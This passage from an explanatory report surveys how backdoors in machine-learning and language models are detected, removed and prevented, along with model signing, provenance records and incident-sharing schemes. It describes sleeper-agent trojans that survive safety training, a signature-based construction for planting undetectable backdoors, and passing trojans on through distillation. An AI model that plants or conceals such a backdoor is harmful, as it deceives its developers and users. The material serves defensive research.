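A language model also has many harmless behaviours that work like trojans. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a phrase that makes a model answer in Spanish. The post argues that a search for arbitrary trojans will therefore produce many false alarms, and that a defender has to know what the attacker wants. Microsoft's results show that a search can find some trojans without that knowledge, but somebody still has to decide which of the behaviours it finds are malicious.

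For language encoders, Zhao and colleagues' *Patronus* narrows the search to pieces of text that give unrelated inputs nearly the same features, as the triggers it studies do. It searches for the trigger text because fine-tuning changes the features but not the trigger. A developer can then watch for that text in use and train the model to ignore it. This method suits trojans that tie a fixed phrase to fixed features, but would probably do little against one that responds to a topic.

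### Microsoft's method for extracting triggers

In February 2026, days after the TrojAI report, Microsoft published a four-step scanner for language models that makes the search for a trigger manageable by getting the model to output poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models fine-tuned on poisoned examples memorise many of them, including the trigger.

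1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. A trojaned model often writes out its poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten best-scoring fragments on more questions and reports a trojan if any of them changes the answers drastically.

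The score in the third step is a loss, averaged over the questions, that is low for a real trigger:

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

Attention determines how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. The first term is low when the question's tokens attend little to the trigger's, which happens in trojaned models, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second term is low when the fragment makes the output unusually predictable, and the third when it makes the model's normal answer unlikely. By contrast, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in trojaned BERT models concentrates on the trigger. Both attention patterns set the trigger apart, but a scanner tuned to one might miss the other.

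Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models with a trojan that makes them repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a trojan that inserts security flaws into code. In one of these, the text it recovered looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

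They also ran two rival methods on some of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the trojan's output instead of its trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy trojan in the prompt, on the theory that models that already have a real trojan learn the dummy one more easily.

| Model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
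| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The original papers on the competing methods reported higher rates, and Microsoft ran the comparison mostly on models it had poisoned itself, so an independent test would be useful.

Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is also limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, testing 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. A hub with three million models would need a far lower rate than this experiment can establish.

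The scanner looks mainly for fixed triggers. *Lethe* (2025) lists several other kinds of trojan, including some that need two or more triggers at once and some that respond to a topic or writing style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a trojan that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the trojan. The test used a single sampling setting, so it was less thorough than Microsoft's procedure, but it suggests that memorised examples are of little use when the trigger isn't a particular phrase.

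The last step is also less general than the rest, because someone has to choose which kinds of misbehaviour to measure. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, says that useful detection must make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour, although the scanner used one measure for repeated sentences and another for flawed code. A scan for those two behaviours would probably miss a trojan that gives plausible but wrong medical advice.

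All the trojans in the study came from fine-tuning. If an attacker poisons the pretraining data and the developer then fine-tunes the model on clean conversations, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the model may well write out the clean conversations instead.

### Probes of a model's activations

A probe looks for signs of a trojan in the numbers that pass between a model's layers, called activations. In a simple version the tester collects the activations h for two contrasting sets of prompts, takes the difference v between their averages, and scores each new input by

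score = v · h

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes of this kind reached an AUROC (the same measure as TrojAI's) above 99% on test models that switched to harmful behaviour when triggered. Even probes made from general contrasting prompts, with no information about the trigger, did this well. However, the researchers had planted simple trojans, and a trojan trained to evade a known probe might not be detected.

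Like STRIP, a probe can detect a trojan only when the input contains the trigger. It could protect a model in use, but testing before release would miss the trojan unless the tester happened to try the trigger.

A probe that detects a trojan's trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the trojan. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the activations of trojaned language models down into many separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control what the model did next. Switching off others suppressed the trojan, so a tester has to find those features to remove it.

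### Removal by fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

Fine-tuning on clean data is the easiest way to try to remove a trojan, but it often fails because clean inputs leave the trigger's weights unchanged. A tester who has reconstructed a trigger can largely avoid this problem with a method Wang and colleagues call unlearning. The tester stamps the trigger on clean pictures, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes on those. This activates the trigger's features, so training can change the weights that connect them to the wrong answer.

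Pruning can work if some neurons respond only to the trigger, the same property that protects a trojan from fine-tuning. These neurons are mostly inactive on clean pictures, so the tester can rank all the neurons by their activity on clean data and delete the least active. But a mostly inactive neuron may also be needed for a rare, genuine case. Wang and colleagues found that an existing pruning method quickly made their traffic-sign model less accurate. A reconstructed trigger also helps with pruning, because the tester can delete the neurons it activates. In Wang and colleagues' models, the 1% of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the trigger were enough to produce the trojan's effect.

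In distillation, the tester trains a new model, the student, to give the same outputs as the suspect model on clean inputs. The trigger never appears in these inputs, so the student has little chance to learn the response to it. However, the student needs a lot of clean data, and a few hundred scans would produce a poor copy of the hospitals' encoder. Distillation also doesn't always remove trojans. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that uses distillation to pass a trojan from a small language model to a larger one.

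Trojans have proved hard to remove from language models. In a 2024 study of trojaned "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues, the trojans survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the trojan harder to find. A later method makes the adversarial changes to the model's activations instead of its input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in the models tested, this method improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

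All these methods may somewhat reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Reese and colleagues point out that if the model never had a trojan, this loss brings no benefit.

### Checking a removal when nobody knows the trigger

Researchers test whether a trojan has been removed by applying its trigger and measuring how often it still works. TrojAI did the same in its removal rounds, giving higher scores when the attack success rate fell and the model kept its accuracy. The owner of a downloaded model can't run this test, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

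The owner can run a detector again, but if the removal was based on a trigger that the detector found, the second run mostly confirms that that trigger no longer works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate trojans in language models, so one harmless result is weak evidence that other triggers have stopped working. The owner could also test the removal procedure by planting a trojan in a copy of the model and checking whether the procedure removes it, though the attacker's trojan may be built differently.

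Even a large reduction in an attack's success rate is not always enough, because an attacker who can make many attempts needs only one to succeed. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, and that a defender can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a model is clean.

### Trojans that nobody can detect

Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn any classifier into a trojaned one that nobody can tell from the original by querying it. The method uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature on a message but only the holder of a secret key can make one.

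In a simplified version, the attacker divides the input into its main content u and some insignificant digits s, such as the last digits of certain pixel values. With F for the honest classifier, the trojaned classifier is

F′(u, s) = the attacker's answer, if s is a valid signature of u

F′(u, s) = F(u, s), otherwise

The attacker can sign any picture by changing digits that no one will notice. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which F′ and F differ. The proof assumes that no one can forge one with a realistic amount of computing. Software updates and secure websites rely on the same assumption.

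This result covers testers who can only send queries. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result, in which the trojan stays hidden even from someone who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. This result applies to certain algorithms that compute a fixed set of random features and train only the part of the model that uses them. The attacker follows the algorithm and uses the data as prescribed, but tampers with the random numbers.

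The theorems prove that no test can find every trojan, but TrojAI's detectors found many ordinary ones. The second theorem also doesn't cover the usual practice of training every layer of a large network. An attacker who can only poison data has no obvious way to make ordinary training produce a signature checker.

An undetectable trojan may still be removable. In the simplified example, the hospitals could round off the last digits of every pixel before giving a scan to the model. This would destroy the signature even if they didn't know whether the model had a trojan. An attacker could hide the signature where rounding wouldn't destroy it, but the general idea still holds. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues on removing trojans without detecting them.

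The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer f is a linear function of the input. Then, for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock, x + r is as random as r. The attacker may have chosen x to contain a trigger, but the model never receives x. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time. The user can repeat the procedure with new random r and take the most common answer.

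The guarantee depends on a known mathematical rule that connects the right answers for different inputs. Nobody knows of such a rule for chest X-rays, where adding random numbers to a scan just produces noise, so the hospitals would have to rely on methods without a proven guarantee.

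## Signatures, provenance records and shared warnings

The hospitals can't prove that the laboratory's encoder has no trojan. They can check that they have the file the laboratory released and find out what went into it, but only if the laboratory signed the file and kept records. They can also learn about problems others have had with the encoder, if those people report them.

### How model signing works

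A hash published beside a file gives little protection if an attacker can replace both. A digital signature is harder to replace because making a new one requires the publisher's private key. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

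1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's repository.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's program downloads the files and checks the signature on the manifest with the publisher's public key. It then recomputes the hashes.

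The user accepts the download only if the signature is valid and every recomputed hash matches the manifest. One signature covers the whole manifest, so if an attacker changes even one file, such as a chat template, the download fails verification.

The user also needs the right public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and the certificate containing the public key from NVIDIA's servers. Checking the signature catches tampering in transit or on somebody else's site. An intruder who controlled NVIDIA's servers might be able to replace all three files undetected, unless the user had kept an older copy of the certificate.

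OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, which spares publishers from managing a long-lived private key. The publisher signs in with an existing account, and the signature is tied to that identity. The user states which identity they expect. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log. *Sentry* (2025) explains that this log helps anyone verify them. A publisher can also search the log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

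### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview from July, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes work with Kaggle, another model hub. Kaggle's upload software signs a model automatically, and its servers verify the signature. As a future step, Maruseac would like programs such as PyTorch to refuse any model whose signature fails verification, which would protect people who don't check signatures themselves. Neither NVIDIA nor OpenSSF reports how many users verify signatures, or whether a check has ever caught a tampered model.

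*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), the best comparison between hubs, measured how often publishers signed their uploads in 2023, before the OpenSSF format existed. The registries included Maven Central for Java software, Docker Hub for packaged applications, and PyPI for Python software.

| Registry | Uploads signed | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% |
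| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central was the only one of the four that required signatures. Requiring them evidently gets publishers to sign, but not always correctly, since only about 71% of uploads there had a valid signature. Most of the failures came from expired or missing public keys, not from tampering. If honest uploads fail the check this often, users will learn to ignore failures. Docker Hub avoided the problem because its software handled most of the signing process and blocked uploads of bad signatures. Kaggle's automatic signing should have the same advantage.

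On Hugging Face, publishers signed 1,240 of about two million changes to repositories, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the rest failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys and declined to share them.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If the laboratory trained its encoder on poisoned pictures, it would sign the trojan too. It would also sign any changes an insider had made to the file beforehand. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged one another's work by tampering with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Signing each checkpoint could have exposed the tampering, which a signature on the finished model alone would not have revealed.

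An impostor can also sign a file, so a signature protects only users who know whose signature to expect. The person who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, for example, could have added a valid signature in their own name. Smith and Ingram describe a similar attack from late 2022, in which someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a component that PyTorch used, and Python's installer installed it instead of the real one. The attacker hadn't altered anyone else's file, so there was no broken signature to find. A rule that accepted the component only with PyTorch's signature would have stopped the attack.

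People who run language models on their own computers usually download a compressed copy, in the form of a quantized GGUF file, often made by someone other than the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the developer's signature covers the original weights, not this copy. If the person who compressed the model signs the copy, users know who is responsible for it, but they still can't tell whether it is faithful to the original.

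Users could settle this by compressing the original themselves and comparing hashes. Ordinary software shows that the approach is practical, since independent builders can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, byte for byte. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. The missing item was always the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. These matter because a program that multiplies and adds in one step rounds numbers differently from one that uses two.

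The gap looks fairly easy to close. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four of the repositories. Using only the model cards, they could not recreate any file in the most common format. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. A single compiler setting removed the differences between the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

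Requiring an exact match would expose a dishonest compressor but not a dishonest developer. If the developer built a model to misbehave only after rounding, an honest user who repeated the compression would get the same bad file and a matching hash. Approximate matching is weaker still. In Liu and Tsai's tests, rounding differences could hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical check missed a targeted change to the model's embeddings.

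### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials adds the model's datasets, its parent models and the steps that produced it. For the hospitals' X-ray model, the list would include the laboratory's encoder and the public dataset of web images used to train that encoder. If someone later discovered that an attacker had bought several of that dataset's domains, the hospitals could tell from the list that they should investigate.

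Provenance records have to be precise to be useful. For a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses, such as LAION-400M, the laboratory would have to record a hash of the pictures it actually used as well as the dataset's name. Records also have to track later changes to a model. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, so a warning that gives only the hash of a bad file won't reach people who use models derived from it.

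OpenSSF plans to connect such records to signatures. Each step in making a model would produce a signed statement, for example that one model is a compressed copy of another or that a developer trained it on a certain dataset. A program called GUAC could then compile the bill of materials automatically and list every model that depends on a faulty dataset. The plan depends on a new file format, because the existing one needs a separate file for each statement, and a model with a long history could need dozens. The designers had not agreed on the new format by July 2026. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but somebody could then delete an unfavorable statement unnoticed.

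The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, addresses the same problem in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which discusses records that nobody can alter without detection. For now these are mostly proposals. Laufer and colleagues found in their survey that a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, so most publishers seem unlikely to write a complete bill of materials by hand.

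### Proving what a model was trained on

Even a signed bill of materials is only the publisher's claim, so researchers have looked for ways to prove that certain data produced certain weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one in 2023. In most such schemes, the developer publishes a hash of the dataset and of the order in which the program will use it before training, then saves checkpoints during training. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals between checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

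Checking only some intervals saves money but catches small deceptions badly. If a developer cheated in m of N intervals and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching the cheat is about

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

If an attacker cheats in one of 1,000 training intervals, checking ten intervals would catch it about 1% of the time. A trojan may need only a few hundred documents, so an attacker could well confine the cheating to a small part of training.

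Retraining a model on different hardware also gives slightly different weights, so the verifier has to allow a margin, which an attacker can use. The developer must not choose the random numbers either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a developer can hide a trojan in those alone. For privacy reasons, the hospitals can't give their scans to a verifier. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle avoid sharing the scans, but it requires too much extra computation to be practical for large models.

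Even a perfect proof would show only which data the developer used. If that data was poisoned, the proof would still be valid and the model would still have the trojan. Proofs would mainly help investigators who later learned that a dataset was poisoned, because they could be certain which models it had affected.

### Databases of attacks and incidents

Conventional software has a well-established warning system, the CVE programme, which gives every publicly disclosed flaw its own number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. Trojans and poisoned datasets have no equivalent, but several organisations collect cases. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections, with figures updated to July 2026. The table shows five of them.

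| Collection | Entries | Where the entries come from | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident monitor | Over 16,600 | Research and news reports | All kinds of AI incident |
| Huntr | Over 2,300 | Registered users | Ordinary security flaws |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Mostly news reports | All kinds of AI incident |
| Anonymous survey by Grosse and others | 32 | Practitioners | AI incidents, including attacks |
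| MITRE case studies | 31 | Research and news reports | Attacks on AI and misuse of it |

MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. It gives security teams a common vocabulary and a checklist of what to test. Its few case studies are a better guide to documented attacks than the thousands of entries in other databases, because most of those entries concern problems such as biased decisions, where there is no attacker. But the number of case studies doesn't show how many attacks happen. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that databases that rely on the news favour visible incidents, and that a technical flaw may never appear because the company fixed it quietly or nobody noticed the attacker.

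Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard report form that describes a weakness separately from the incidents it causes. This suits shared models, since a single trojaned encoder could cause incidents in many places. The form also records where in the supply chain the weakness arose, so that somebody can warn the other users. In late 2025 the European standards body ETSI chose it as the basis for a standard. That suggests interest, but it doesn't show that organisations will fill in the form.

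### Government schemes for sharing warnings

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership of government agencies, companies and foreign governments. The playbook tells partners how to report incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, what protections apply to the information, and what the agency will do with it (CISA, 2025). Taking part is voluntary. There seems to be no public count of the reports partners have made or of the attacks those reports helped to stop.

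The US government proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Many industries, including healthcare, already have an ISAC, through which members exchange warnings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office to create the new one. Seven months later it didn't exist. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes an official who called it an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. In early July 2026, the newest item on CyberScoop's page about the centre was from February.

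AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announces the launch of a private body that has the same name as the government's centre but is separate from it. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres instead. IT-ISAC has an interest in that answer, but the argument has some merit. Hospitals already have a centre they can report to, and an attack on an X-ray model matters more to other hospitals than to banks. But a publisher whose model is used in ten industries would prefer to send one warning.

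Legal protection for people who share information has become less certain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies that share details of threats. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that Congress had extended it only to 30 January 2026, and that the House had included a further extension to 30 September in a spending package. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that the government set up ANCHOR-CI, a new council for operators of critical infrastructure, in July 2026. Health-ISAC says in *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that the council lacks its predecessor's liability protections, which had let executives discuss incidents without fear of regulators or antitrust claims. Without those protections, a hospital's lawyers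 could reasonably advise it not to discuss incidents with the council.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It recommends using reliable sources, keeping provenance records, and using hashes and digital signatures. These are sensible measures, but the guidance is voluntary, and there is no public data on how many organisations follow it.

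The European Union has made some reporting compulsory, under rules that Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents from 2 August 2026. But an amendment delays the main requirements for such systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Under a separate article, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office.

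These duties will probably produce few early warnings about shared models. An incident is serious only if harm has occurred, so a developer who finds a trojan in testing may have nothing to report. A university that uploads a small encoder is unlikely to be either kind of provider. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that the law requires operators to keep logs for at least six months, and that a slow attack may take longer than that to discover.

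### What practitioners are exposed to

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could access and compared the answers with what each attack requires.

| Situation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They fine-tune models made by others | 48.1% |
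| Outsiders can submit inputs, but don't have the model (black-box adversarial examples) | 34.6% |
| Outsiders can download the model | 7.7% |
| Outsiders can reach the final training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data and submit inputs (trojans from poisoned data) | 4.7% |
| Outsiders have the model and can submit inputs (white-box adversarial examples) | 4.1% |

The low figures for training data understate the risk. Among respondents whose final training data was closed to outsiders, more than 40% had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it before it was collected. Nearly half of all respondents could also receive a trojan in a downloaded model, even if nobody tampered with their data.

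Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers assume attackers have too much power. Of 32 papers on trojans, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, which few outsiders could do. That criticism was fair in 2023, but later work found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a trojan, whatever the size of the dataset. An attacker would need much less power to do that. The survey measured exposure rather than attacks, and most respondents worked for companies in Europe or North America.

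Attacks that exploit a model's mathematics are still rarely documented. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, report that attackers strongly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with software. They still recommend preparing for the rarer attacks because the possible harm is large and growing as agents gain more freedom.

### Why organisations don't defend or report

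Some practitioners don't know about the attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks on models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study of 28 organisations in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. But knowledge may not be enough, since people in the survey by Grosse and colleagues who knew more about AI security were no more likely to restrict access to their models or data.

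Organisations that notice an attack seldom tell anyone. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. Participants said there was no trusted forum for sharing information about attacks, and that bureaucracy, policy and company culture discouraged sharing it. They also thought that many security teams couldn't recognise an attack on a model and might have little reason to learn. The JCDC playbook partly addressed the lack of a forum, but the stalled AI-ISAC suggests that the rest of the problem remains.

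It is also unclear what counts as a weakness. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses confuse a face-recognition system. The person might be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun. A software company can usually repair a flaw with a small update, but repairing a model may require expensive retraining, reduce its accuracy or be impossible. A publisher who can't fix a problem has less reason to announce it.

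Reports can also do harm. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts warned that a detailed report may leak personal data or trade secrets, and that attackers may target the reporting system, which would hold descriptions of many unrepaired weaknesses. Publishing a trojan's trigger would help users block it, but would also show everybody how to activate it in copies that no hub can recall. Participants in the 2022 workshop disagreed about how open developers should be, though many opposed disclosing every weakness publicly. The usual compromise in software, warning the maker and the main users privately and publishing later, works poorly for a public model whose users nobody has listed.

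### Who pays and who benefits

The underlying difficulty is that a publisher pays for precautions that mostly benefit other people. Suppose a security check costs c, and there is a probability p that it prevents an attack. If the attack would cost the publisher ℓ and all the downstream users together D, the check is worth its price to the publisher only if

pℓ > c

but worth its price overall if

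p(ℓ + D) > c

Say the check costs $20,000 and has a 1% chance of preventing an attack that would cost the publisher $100,000 and each of 1,000 users $5,000. The publisher can expect to save only $1,000, so it will skip the check. The publisher and users together can expect to save $51,000. A volunteer who publishes models for free has even less reason to pay.

The publisher also holds most of the evidence. A clinic that sees an odd mistake has one scan and a file of weights. The publisher has the training data and checkpoints that might explain the mistake, but could be blamed if they did. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that several promising defences, including provenance records, depend on a degree of cooperation between institutions that doesn't yet exist.

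Hubs are in the best position to change this. They can sign every upload automatically, as Kaggle's software does, or require publishers to sign, as Maven Central has since 2005. A hub could start with its most popular repositories and ask their publishers for a bill of materials as well. Large customers could make the same demands in their contracts. None of these measures needs new research, but a hub that asks too much may lose publishers to less demanding hubs.

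Once the three hospitals publish their own model, they are upstream too. They could sign it, name the encoder and its hash, keep their checkpoints, and ask clinics to register before downloading so that the hospitals can warn them later. If a clinic then reported that the model had missed a collapsed lung, the hospitals would face the same choice as any other publisher. They would hold the evidence, and their own lawyers would be advising caution. They would do better to agree beforehand on who investigates such a report and how soon the other clinics hear about it.
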